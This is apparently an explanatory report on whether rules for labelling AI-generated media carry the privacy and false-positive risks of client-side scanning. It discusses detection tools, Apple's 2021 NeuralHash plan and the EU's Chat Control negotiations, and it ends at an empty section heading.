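# Do rules to detect or label AI-generated media carry the risks of client-side scanning?

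## What the rules ask for, and what client-side scanning is

Rules on AI-generated media are laws that require companies to make synthetic images, sound, video and text recognisable as synthetic. Some apply to the makers of generators. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires them to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). Others apply to the services where people share such material. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to check the files that users post for data about their origin. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes laws and bills with related duties in China, South Korea and India.

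Client-side scanning comes from a separate debate about encryption and crime. In client-side scanning, software on a user's own device checks content against a list or model chosen by someone else, before encryption or after decryption, and can act on or report a match. Its proponents have mostly wanted to use it to find images of child sexual abuse. Many security researchers think it is dangerous whatever its purpose.

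Client-side scanning and rules about AI-generated media can both lead to machines examining people's media for a category that somebody else has chosen, so the researchers' objections to scanning phones may also apply to some labelling laws. A platform that must find unlabelled AI images has to examine every image on it, but a company can label its own generator's output without examining anybody's photographs.

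### Encryption and the move to the device

Technology companies were checking files for abuse images long before anyone proposed doing it on phones. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes the usual method. A platform computes a short code for every image it stores or carries, and compares the codes with a database of known abuse images from a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such material. This requires the server to be able to read the image.

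End-to-end encryption prevents a service from reading the data it carries, because only the sender and the recipient can decrypt that data. WhatsApp and Signal use this encryption for messages, and Apple offers it for files stored in iCloud.

Police forces disliked strong encryption well before it reached ordinary phones. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Landau, 2021), a short essay that accompanies a technical paper of the same name, describes the history of this dispute in the United States. In 1992 the FBI predicted that encryption would make 60 percent of criminal wiretaps useless within three years. The National Security Agency then designed Clipper, a system for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of every key, and neither industry nor other countries would use it. Two decades later the FBI's director, James Comey, pressed for "exceptional access", meaning strong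 encryption with a way in for authorised searches. Technologists replied that a way in for the police would weaken everyone's security, and the Obama administration sided with them.

Client-side scanning avoids the dispute over keys by leaving the encryption in place and reading content on the device, before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. A group of scientists writing in Euronews (2023) argued that existing detection of known abuse images works only because some services lack end-to-end encryption. A general duty to detect would therefore force services that have it to either switch it off or scan devices.

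*Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey, describes the usual design. The phone holds a hashing function, which turns an image into a code, and a database of codes for known illegal images. When the user is about to send a picture, the phone computes its code and compares it with the database. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) write in *Bugs in our Pockets* that after a match the software might, depending on its design, warn the user, alert a parent, or send the picture to a server for a second automated check and perhaps review by a person, who can report it to the police. The database is updated along with the phone's software.

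Moving the check from a server to the phone creates technical problems as well as political ones. A server can run large models and compare patterns across millions of accounts, and the company keeps control of the list it checks against. A phone has less computing power, and *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation in encrypted systems, warns that a malicious user may be able to discover the list if every device carries a copy.

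### Five tools and what each can prove

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that slightly altered copies get the same or a similar code. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, measures how strongly broad patterns of light and dark appear in it, and records the result as a 256-bit code. Two pictures match if their codes differ in few enough bits. Hash matching needs a list of images that somebody has already found and judged, and a match shows that a picture closely resembles one of them. It cannot find new pictures, which is why *Outside Looking In* calls it effective only for content that people share more than once.

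Longer lists also produce more false matches, because each picture is compared with every entry. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service holding millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million or lower for each comparison. Even at that rate, a list of one million entries produces on average one false match for every ten innocent pictures.

A classifier is a trained model that estimates whether content belongs to a category. Its developer collects examples from inside and outside the category, trains the model to tell them apart, and picks a score above which the model flags content. Because a classifier doesn't need to match content to a known item, it can find images that no one has reported before. A flag is weaker evidence than a hash match, because it shows only that an image shares features with the training examples from inside the category. A parent's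 photograph of a child in the bath may share some of those features.

An AI-content detector is a classifier that judges whether content was made by AI. It relies on traces in the content itself, such as odd texture or an unusual distribution of fine detail, rather than a hidden mark or attached record. It needs training images from generators like the one that made the picture, and generators change quickly. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ready-made detectors on images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Most were about as accurate as random guessing. Several labelled nearly everything as real. One of these, AIDE, correctly identified 99.3% of the real photographs but only 0.1% of the generated images. Retraining on a sample from the same 26 generators helped a great deal, but the best detector still reached only 88.5% accuracy and wrongly flagged about one real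 photograph in ten.

Those images had gone through little processing, unlike most files on the internet. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, put images through chains of compression, blurring, resizing and similar changes. Even mild processing cut performance sharply, largely because the detectors began to flag more real photographs. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) examined 10,866 AI-generated images from actual posts and found that detectors caught a falling share of them between 2023 and 2025, while the rate of false alarms stayed about level. The two results differ but are compatible, because new generators leave fewer of the traces that older detectors look for, and processing can make a real photograph look suspicious. Young and colleagues at Microsoft are more hopeful about proprietary detectors. They put the accuracy of these detectors at roughly 95% for known generators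 when nobody is trying to fool them, but still advise against relying on them alone.

The two remaining tools depend on somebody's cooperation when the content is created. A watermark is a hidden signal in the pixels, sound or words of generated content. (Visible logos are also watermarks, but the word here means the hidden kind.) The generator, or a program that runs after it, adds the signal by making changes too small for people to notice, and a matching detector tests for it. Watermarking therefore requires access to the content before release and the right detector later. A positive result is good evidence that a particular system marked the file, provided the detector has not erred and nobody has forged the signal. A negative result proves very little, since the file may come from a generator that adds no watermark, or someone may have removed it.

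Even a positive result depends on how strictly the detector checks. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the standard detector for every version of TrustMark, an openly available watermark, detected a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images. They recommend testing for the specific message that a verifier expects. The content of that message also matters for privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that some watermarks show only that they are present, while others can hold more data and could carry information about the tool's user without that user's knowledge.

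A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, describing how, when and with what tools someone made or edited it. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it, and users see it under the name Content Credentials. A camera or editing program writes the record and signs it together with the file, using a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature with a matching public key and look up whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. A successful check shows that this signer vouched for the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be false, because a signer can be mistaken or lie. The record is also easily lost, since a screenshot doesn't include it and some platforms remove it on upload. Some systems therefore add a watermark to the file that points to a stored copy of the record.

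A record may name a person, or only a device or program. Signing relies on certificates used to verify the signer. Microsoft is exploring ways to check authenticity while protecting the signer's identity, from pseudonyms to stronger forms of anonymity.

### Three places where a duty can fall

Rules on marking at source require the maker of a generator or camera to add a watermark or provenance record when content is created. They don't require a search, because the generator marks every picture, whether it shows a cat or a forged passport, and the company doesn't need to know which. But a mark is useful only if somebody reads it, so a marking law gives someone a reason to check content for marks.

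Platform checking is a duty on a service to examine what users upload for marks or signs of AI generation. This involves looking at everyone's files, though often these are files their owners have chosen to publish. A service may also carry private messages without end-to-end encryption, which its servers can read. Spivack (2024), in *Synthetic Content*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, warns that some ways of detecting synthetic content may require analyzing private conversations.

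The third possibility is checking on the device, which can reach material a person never shares. Abelson and colleagues suggest drawing the line according to whether the user is in a private space, regardless of the hardware. By that test, an encrypted messenger is private even though its messages cross a company's servers, and a blog is public even if its author hosts it on a home computer.

Where a check runs does not determine which tool a company uses. Perceptual hashing works on a server or a phone, and a phone could also look for watermarks. Someone who knows only that a law requires "detection" can't tell where the check runs or what it looks for.

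### What the researchers fear and what supporters want

Four objections to client-side scanning recur. The first is false positives, which are items wrongly flagged as belonging to the target category. A system that checks everybody will cast suspicion on innocent people. The second is scope expansion, the later use of a checking system for targets, places or purposes it was not introduced for, which may require only a new list or a software update. The third is evasion. Determined offenders will alter their files or move to other software, so the scanner will be left checking careless offenders and innocent people. The fourth is surveillance. A check on every device, without suspicion or a warrant, gives whoever controls it a way to search people's private lives.

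Supporters of scanning are concerned first with the children shown in abuse images. When an EU law that allowed services to scan messages voluntarily was about to lapse in April 2026, Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), a statement by 247 organisations, called detection at scale "indispensable" for dealing with millions of abuse images and videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) asked for a lasting law that would let services continue detecting such material voluntarily. On privacy, Landau reports supporters' argument that a check on the phone itself reveals nothing about people who have no abuse images.

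Rules on AI-generated media have broader and vaguer aims. Their supporters want to protect people from fraud and deception. Spivack's examples include a robocall in a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice that discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting in the 2024 primary, a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, financial scams, and fabricated sexual images of real people. Protecting children is another aim, because generators can produce abuse images.

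The targets call for different responses to a match. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in many countries, so finding one is a reason to call the police. Most AI-generated pictures are lawful and many are harmless, so finding one is usually a reason to add a label. A mistaken label may annoy a photographer, but it does much less harm than a mistaken report to the police.

### How many flags are correct

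The dispute over false positives turns partly on arithmetic that many people find surprising. Three numbers decide what share of a system's flags are correct. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all checked items that really belong to the target category. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those targets that the system flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of all other items that it flags by mistake. Then:

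share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a service checks 100 million items, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are true targets. A system that detects 99% of the targets raises 990 correct flags. If it also flags 0.1% of the other items, it raises about 100,000 wrong flags. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is then correct, even though the system classifies about 99.9% of items correctly. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

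This is why the researchers are alarmed about scale. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports their view that current systems produce too many false positives and false negatives to work across hundreds of millions of users. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, which answers an earlier, similar letter, makes two fair points. First, estimates of millions of daily errors need to be based on a measured error rate, and the letter's signatories had complained that no open evaluation existed. Second, society keeps using radar guns and airport scanners despite their mistakes because there are procedures for handling them. The Centre adds that critics once predicted a very large number of false alarms from PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash for known abuse images, and that this did not happen.

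PhotoDNA's record is better evidence for matching known images than for using classifiers to find new ones, which is harder. The record is also difficult to audit because, as Abelson and colleagues complained in 2021, nobody publishes proper statistics on what happens to the reports. The point about procedures is stronger. In the example above, a second check with the same error rates would leave about 980 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so roughly nine in ten would be right. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and two models trained on similar pictures may well get the same ones wrong. If a person does the second check, a stranger has to look at 100,000 innocent files, some of them private photographs.

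AI-generated media is common, so a much larger share of a detector's flags would be correct than in the first example. Suppose one in five images on a platform is synthetic, and the platform uses the best retrained detector from Ding and colleagues' test, which caught 87.3% of generated images and wrongly flagged 10.3% of real ones. About two-thirds of its flags would be correct, but it would still wrongly flag more than 8 million out of 100 million images. How much this harms the people whose real images are flagged depends largely on what the platform does next.

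The same questions therefore need asking of every scanning proposal and every labelling law:

- Who checks: the maker of a generator, a platform, the user's own device, or anyone who cares to?
- Where does the check run, and does it cover everything on a device or only what a person uploads?
- Does it reach private messages, and if so, does it reach encrypted ones?
- What follows a match: a label, a warning, removal, or a report to the authorities?
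- Who can change the target, and would anyone outside notice?
- Does the mark or the match identify a person, or only a tool?

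## Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on iPhones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for client-side scanning since 2018, and Abelson and colleagues call Apple's plan the first concrete design. It could eventually have run on more than a billion devices. The check covered only photos on their way to iCloud, so a user who turned iCloud Photos off would avoid it altogether. (Apple announced warnings about nude pictures on children's phones at the same time, but those used a separate system.)

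Apple could have compared the photos on its own servers, as other companies did. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) presents checking them on the phone as more private, because Apple would learn nothing about a user's photos unless the account held a collection of known abuse images. Most of the design's complexity comes from trying to keep that promise.

### From a photo to a sealed voucher

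The process would start with child protection organisations such as NCMEC, which hold the known abuse images. They would give Apple a list of codes, one for each image, computed with Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash. Apple cannot legally possess the images and would never see them. Unlike PDQ, NeuralHash requires identical codes for a match.

In a security review of its own design, Apple (2021) promised to keep only codes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently. It would then blind the list, or encrypt it so that a phone could compare photos with it but not read it. Every user in the world would receive the same list inside the operating system.

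Before uploading a photo, the phone computes the photo's NeuralHash and compares it with the list without learning the result. This is a form of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items they share without revealing the rest to each other. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021), a post on the cryptography blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains the calculation. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Apple picks a secret number *α*. A public function turns each photo code *x* into a point *H*(*x*) on an elliptic curve, a curve with its own rule for adding points. For every code on the list, Apple stores the point *αH*(*x*). It also gives phones the point *αg*, where *g* is a fixed public point. The phone can't read the list because no known method lets an ordinary computer distinguish these stored points from random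 ones in a practical amount of time.

The photo's code determines where in the list the phone should look. The phone takes the point *P* that it finds there, picks two random numbers *β* and *γ*, and computes:

*Q* = *βH*(*x*) + *γg*

*S* = *βP* + *γ*(*αg*)

If the photo is on the list, then *P* = *αH*(*x*), and it follows that *S* = *αQ*. The phone derives a key from *S*, uses it to lock a small file called a safety voucher, and sends *Q* along with it. Apple knows *α*, so it can work out *αQ* and open the voucher. If the photo is not on the list, *S* is a random point that Apple has no way to compute, and the voucher stays shut. (Each code may sit in either of two places, so the phone does the calculation twice.)

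### Thirty matches and one in a trillion

Opening a single voucher would still not show Apple the photo. The voucher holds a low-resolution copy under a second layer of encryption, along with one share of the key that decrypts it. The phone uses the same key for all the vouchers in an account and splits it so that Apple needs about thirty shares to rebuild it. With fewer shares, Apple learns nothing about the key.

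The number of matches could reveal something about a person, so the phone occasionally sends a dummy voucher. Apple can open it, but it contains random numbers instead of a share of the key. Decentralized Thoughts gives the example of an account with 95 vouchers that Apple can open. If 25 are real matches and 70 are dummies, Apple cannot rebuild the key or tell how many of the 95 are real.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could see low-resolution copies of only the matching photos. Apple's servers would check those copies against the list again, using a second, independent hash. Then an Apple employee would look at them. If the photos showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, and the user could appeal.

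Apple said this system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. To measure NeuralHash's errors, it compared 100 million ordinary photographs with codes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography produced none. Apple then assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos. It describes this as a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the margin is about a factor of 33.

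The arithmetic supports the claim. Suppose that false matches occur independently and that someone stores five million photos. At Apple's pessimistic rate, that library would contain five false matches on average, and the chance of at least thirty would be about 3 in 100 trillion. With a billion accounts and an error rate of one in a trillion a year, Apple would wrongly flag an average of one account every thousand years, before any human review. Requiring many matches per person, instead of acting on each one, is a good answer to the base-rate problem. But the figure covers only accidental matches, not people who make false matches on purpose or a list that contains the wrong images.

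### Who can be searched

*Bugs in our Pockets* appeared two months after Apple's announcement, and a revised version followed in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2024. The paper's fourteen authors include several inventors of modern cryptography. They wrote that Apple had used some of the best people in the field and still had not produced a trustworthy system.

Abelson and colleagues mainly argue that a scanner on a phone could reach everything stored there, including notes, drafts and photographs that the owner never meant to share, while a scanner on a server can reach only what people send to that server. Apple limited its check to uploads, but it set that limit in software. They say that a small change would make the scanner report any targeted picture on the phone, whether or not its owner had shared it or backed it up.

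Apple responded to this kind of worry before the paper came out. It argued that it could not secretly give one person a different scanner, because the matching code would be part of an operating system that is the same for all users, and outside researchers could inspect it. This protects against secret changes, but not against a government that openly orders a change by law.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* also argues that client-side scanning removes a financial limit on police searches. Democracies restrain these searches partly by making them expensive. An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, and investigators first had to convince a judge that they needed it. Once every phone contains a scanner, searching one more person costs almost nothing and requires no suspicion. The paper therefore classes client-side scanning as bulk interception, and argues that countries that prohibit bulk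 interception should also prohibit client-side scanning.

The most detailed defence of client-side scanning came from Ian Levy, then technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, then technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) stress that they are not stating government policy. They argue that critics have examined scanners in isolation, although the risks depend on the service around them. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

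According to Levy and Robinson, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021, some of them incomplete or mistaken, and 20,038 went on to local police forces. That year more than 6,500 people in Britain were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson admit that they can't show how many of those cases depended on the reports, but many such reports come from server checks that end-to-end encryption prevents.

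Levy and Robinson respond to concerns about the danger of putting a scanner on the phone by pointing out that people already run antivirus programs and operating systems with deeper access than a messaging app would have. Abelson and colleagues answer that antivirus software works for the device's owner, while a scanner works against them. Levy and Robinson dispute this, since a scanner can protect users from receiving abuse images and warn children before they send pictures of themselves. Their comparison is fairly persuasive about hacking, because phones already depend on powerful software that an attacker might take over. It is less persuasive about pressure from governments, because a system that already reports people to the authorities would be unusually easy to redirect.

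### A list that outsiders cannot read

If somebody added the code of a photograph from the Tiananmen Square protests to the list, the same software would find people who have that photograph. Outsiders would struggle to notice the addition, because the organisations that hold the images can't publish them, as they are illegal to possess. The codes must also stay hidden, because offenders could use them to test which pictures are safe to send. Abelson and colleagues conclude that this secrecy is incompatible with public accountability. They give the example of Green Dam, software that China required on new PCs in 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for and reported phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

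Apple had anticipated the problem and designed several safeguards. A political photograph would reach the list only if organisations under two different governments both submitted it. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list, a short code that changes if the list does, and users could compare it with the fingerprint of the list on their phones. An outside auditor could confirm that Apple had added nothing of its own. Apple's reviewers would check whether a matched picture showed child abuse, so they would dismiss a picture of a protest. Apple said it would refuse any request to add other material to the list or to have its reviewers report it.

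Abelson and colleagues doubted that Apple could keep this promise. They pointed out that governments can cooperate, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same codes. They also cited occasions when Apple had given way to governments. It had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in September 2021, weeks after announcing the scanning plan, it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

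Levy and Robinson take the risk of a corrupted list seriously. They accept that a government might coerce the people who manage it, and they think it sensible to assume that at least one of those people has a sexual interest in children. Their remedy resembles Apple's but goes further. The world's child protection charities would agree on a single list and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and any comparison with an altered list would fail. Independent auditors would inspect the underlying images. The law currently prevents such inspections, but they expect governments could change it.

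These measures would make it difficult to alter the list in secret. The public would still have to trust the few people allowed to see what is on it, because a fingerprint shows only that everyone has the same list. Cryptography also cannot stop a parliament from deciding that the list should include terrorist propaganda. The EU had already named terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse when it discussed access to encrypted material.

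An experiment at Imperial College London suggests that even an honest audit of the images could fail to reveal that a system also searches for a particular person. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a perceptual hash to find copies of known images and also to recognise one person's face. It identified that person 67% of the time in photographs not used in its training, and was no worse at finding copies. It did not recognise faces in general, which would make the hidden function hard to discover. An attacker needed to add only one image to the list to switch the function on, and because that image would look illegal, an auditor would think it belonged there.

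The experiment assumes an attacker who supplies the hashing software and sees the flagged pictures. A government that requires companies to install its scanner could be such an attacker. The assumption fits Apple's plan less well, because Apple wrote NeuralHash, and its second hash and human reviewers should have rejected ordinary photographs of faces. The two-government rule would have offered less protection than these checks, since the attacker could send the same illegal-looking image to both organisations. An audit would therefore have to cover the hashing model as well as the list, and a model with millions of parameters is much harder to inspect than a collection of pictures.

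### False matches made on purpose

An early version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14, the operating system then on most iPhones. Programmers extracted it within about two weeks of Apple's announcement. Within 48 hours of the program's publication, anonymous users had altered harmless pictures so that their codes matched those of other, unrelated pictures, and somebody had released a tool for making more. Abelson and colleagues also show two accidental matches between different pictures in ImageNet, a research collection of 14 million images.

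An enemy could send such pictures to a journalist or a political opponent, hoping to get the recipient reported. Protesters, or people who trade in abuse images, could upload large numbers of such pictures to overwhelm Apple's reviewers.

Apple's safeguards protect fairly well against attempts to frame someone. An attacker would need to get about thirty doctored pictures into the victim's iCloud library and also fool a second hash, which Apple kept secret. On his blog Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla of Mozilla noted that if that hash leaked, Apple could replace it without changing anything on users' phones. Even if the attack got past both hashes, a reviewer would see a harmless picture. Levy and Robinson add that a report normally passes through a company moderator, NCMEC and a national police agency before anyone acts on it, although they concede that a few companies skip the moderator.

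Flooding is harder to prevent, since every picture that fools both hashes takes up a reviewer's time. None of these checks helps a person who is sent genuine abuse images, which people already do to harass journalists. Scanning on servers has the same weakness, but automatic reporting could make such attacks easier to carry out on many people at once.

### How easily offenders could escape

Perceptual hashes tolerate accidental changes to a picture much better than deliberate ones. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five hashing algorithms, including PDQ but not NeuralHash. In each of ten runs, they took a new sample of 1,000 images from a database of 100,000 ordinary ones and tried to alter each image so that it looked much the same but no longer matched its original. All 10,000 attempts succeeded against four of the algorithms, and all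 but one succeeded against the fifth.

The scanner's operator could respond by accepting looser matches, but in the same experiment the attacks still worked at the loosest settings tested, where the algorithms wrongly flagged between 14.7% and 73% of unrelated images. Adding altered copies to the list would not help much either, because each attack could produce many versions with very different codes.

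Even the strictest settings gave false-positive rates above 0.02%. Jain and colleagues estimate that this would mean more than a million wrongly flagged images a day on WhatsApp, whose users were sharing 4.5 billion images daily in 2017. Apple's measured rate of three in 100 million would produce about 135 a day. The rates probably differ because the algorithms differ, the two teams tested them on different photographs, and NeuralHash accepts only identical codes. Requiring identical codes reduces false matches, but any alteration that changes the code will prevent a match.

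Offenders could have avoided Apple's check even more easily by turning off iCloud Photos. Levy and Robinson agree that determined offenders who trade images with each other will use modified software, but argue that this matters less for other crimes. For instance, a child being groomed by an adult has no reason to disable a safety feature. They suggest putting a language model on the child's phone to detect when a conversation is becoming dangerous, warn the child and encourage them to report it. A moderator would see the messages only if the child chose to send them.

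Apple's system was designed to look for collections of known abuse images, and the people most likely to keep such collections have the strongest reason to avoid it. It might still have caught many of them. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million reports in 2021, so plenty of people share abuse images on services that check for them. But Levy and Robinson believe that many of those reports concern people who pass on a shocking picture in disgust or as a misguided joke. An account with thirty matches would be stronger evidence of a serious offender than a single report. Apple never ran the system, so nobody knows how many such accounts it would have found.

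### The withdrawal

*A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*, a personal blog post dated 4 September 2021, noted that Apple had postponed the launch. Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing its design in advance and for pausing after people found attacks on NeuralHash. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. At the same time, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which would prevent it from checking the photos of anyone who turned the encryption on.

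Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, in reply to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted it to detect and remove abuse images from iCloud. Apple said that scanning privately stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and demands to search for other kinds. In 2021, it had offered the two-government rule, the audits and the human reviewers as its answer to concerns about such surveillance and demands.

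In December 2024 a woman sued Apple over the decision in a federal court in California. Her abuser had photographed her as a small child and shared the pictures online. She argued that Apple had announced a way to find such images and then failed to use it, leaving victims to suffer as the pictures continued to circulate.

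## The EU's proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material

Apple could abandon its scanner because no law required one. In May 2022, while Apple's plan was still on hold, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a regulation that would have required services that store files or carry messages to detect, report and remove child abuse material. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on the later negotiations, these services would also have had to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Opponents call the proposal Chat Control.

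The proposal's main instrument was the detection order, which would have let authorities require a particular service, even one with end-to-end encryption, to search its users' content. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, reports that the original draft relied on client-side scanning for encrypted services. An order could therefore have forced an encrypted messenger to add a check like Apple's, and the messenger's operator could not have dropped it after public criticism.

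### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the regulation. The Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It rejected client-side scanning and accepted detection orders only against suspicious users, with a judicial authority's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort.

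The governments took two years longer to agree. They take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and five of them in the chair (Czechia, Spain, Belgium, Hungary and Poland) failed to find a workable compromise (Euronews, 2025). Denmark then tried to revive compulsory scanning, even for encrypted services, but failed. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, attributes this to opposition from several states and to worries about data protection and mass surveillance. On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed on a text without detection orders. It would let companies keep scanning voluntarily by making the temporary law that allows this permanent.

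Some critics thought it was misleading to call the scanning "voluntary". Ken Macon, whom Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, argued that the text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned. The Council wanted to sort services into three risk categories and impose more requirements on the riskiest, which might have led companies to scan users' messages to avoid a high-risk rating. This is now less of a concern, because by June 2026 the government chairing the Council no longer planned to pursue the categories.

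The three institutions began negotiations, known as trilogues, in December 2025. The Parliament would let authorities compel a company to search the accounts of particular users only. The Council would not compel any company to search, but it would let companies search the messages of everyone who uses an unencrypted service.

Limiting searches to suspects would greatly reduce false accusations. In the earlier example of a service that checks 100 million items, fewer than 1 flag in 100 was correct. If a judge restricted the same software to suspects, and 1 in 100 of their images were illegal, about 91 flags in 100 would be correct.

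Governments have doubts about the Parliament's plan. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports their argument that investigators can already pursue suspects in other ways, such as by requesting their data from the company. A targeted search also can't find offenders whom nobody suspects yet, which is the use of scanning that its supporters value most.

### A temporary law that lapsed and came back

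Since December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered online messaging services. Companies could no longer lawfully scan messages for abuse material without an exception, so the EU created a temporary one in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

The Commission asked to extend the exception by two years, but the Parliament wanted a much narrower one. Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against the proposal, says in a post that Tsai quotes that the Parliament voted against the automated assessment of unknown material by one vote. Talks with the Council failed, and on 26 March 2026 the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The exception lapsed a week later. Some large companies kept scanning, which Meister describes as illegal from April at the latest.

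The Council then adopted its own version of the law the Parliament had just rejected, a step the Council's chair had called unprecedented in these circumstances. This moved the law to a second reading, where the Parliament can reject a text only by a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote. Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) called the procedures "Byzantine-like". The Parliament amended the text on 9 July, and the governments approved it on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining.

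Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 lets messaging services scan for child abuse material until 3 April 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, so WhatsApp and Signal are exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The companies that scan voluntarily are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

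Unlike Apple's check, scanning under this law can run on a company's own servers, where it cannot examine a photograph that never leaves the phone. But it does cover private messages, including those of people under no suspicion.

### Known images, new images and grooming

The permanent law could allow companies to look for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming. A leaked diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 from Germany's mission to the EU shows that governments disagree about which of these to include. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, at least nine countries want voluntary scanning to cover all three. Several others would allow it for known and new images, and some only for known images. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. The Parliament would accept scanning only for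 known images, and only when a judge has approved a search of specific users.

Perceptual hashes can find only known images. To find new ones, a company needs a classifier to detect whether a picture shows a child and whether the scene is abusive. Even determining whether the person is a child can be hard, since a 19-year-old may look 16.

Grooming is even harder to detect. Offenders write new messages to each child, so matching against old conversations would miss most of them. Grooming is defined by the adult's intention, which may not be visible in any single message. A classifier has to infer it from a series of messages and from clues about the two people's ages. An affectionate uncle or two teenagers flirting may write much the same things. Scanning for grooming is also more intrusive, since the software has to analyse what people say to each other.

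AI-content detectors are also classifiers and have the same difficulty with unfamiliar material. But their mistakes are harder to correct. A trained reviewer can often see that a picture flagged as abuse is an innocent beach photograph, but may be unable to tell by looking whether AI made a picture.

Image generators also strengthen the case for searching for new abuse images, because offenders can use them to produce pictures that are not yet on any list of known material. A government that wants companies to find synthetic abuse images quickly therefore has a reason to support classifiers, even if it has no interest in detecting other AI-generated media.

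### What the error figures count

According to Levy and Robinson, about one in five of the reports that Britain's National Crime Agency received in 2021 went on to local police forces. A report can concern a genuine abuse image and still lack the information police need to identify anyone, so this figure does not mean that the software was wrong four times out of five.

The share of reports that police find useless can also make software look more accurate than it is, because police never see the flags that a company's own moderators dismiss. It is therefore a poor measure of how often a classifier is wrong. To show the error rate, a company would have to publish how many items its software checked, how many it flagged and how many of those flags its reviewers rejected, with separate figures for known images, new images and grooming.

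A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, says the Commission's assessment of voluntary scanning under the temporary law does not make clear whether mass scanning is proportionate. EU law allows governments to restrict privacy only as far as is necessary and proportionate, which is hard to judge when nobody has measured the benefits or the harms well.

Under the draft regulation, companies would send their reports to a new EU agency, the EU Centre, which could not forward or keep any that are "manifestly unfounded". This should spare some innocent people a police inquiry. But negotiators have provisionally agreed that users would not be told about a report for six months, so someone the software wrongly flagged might have no early chance to explain.

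### The scientists and the child-protection groups

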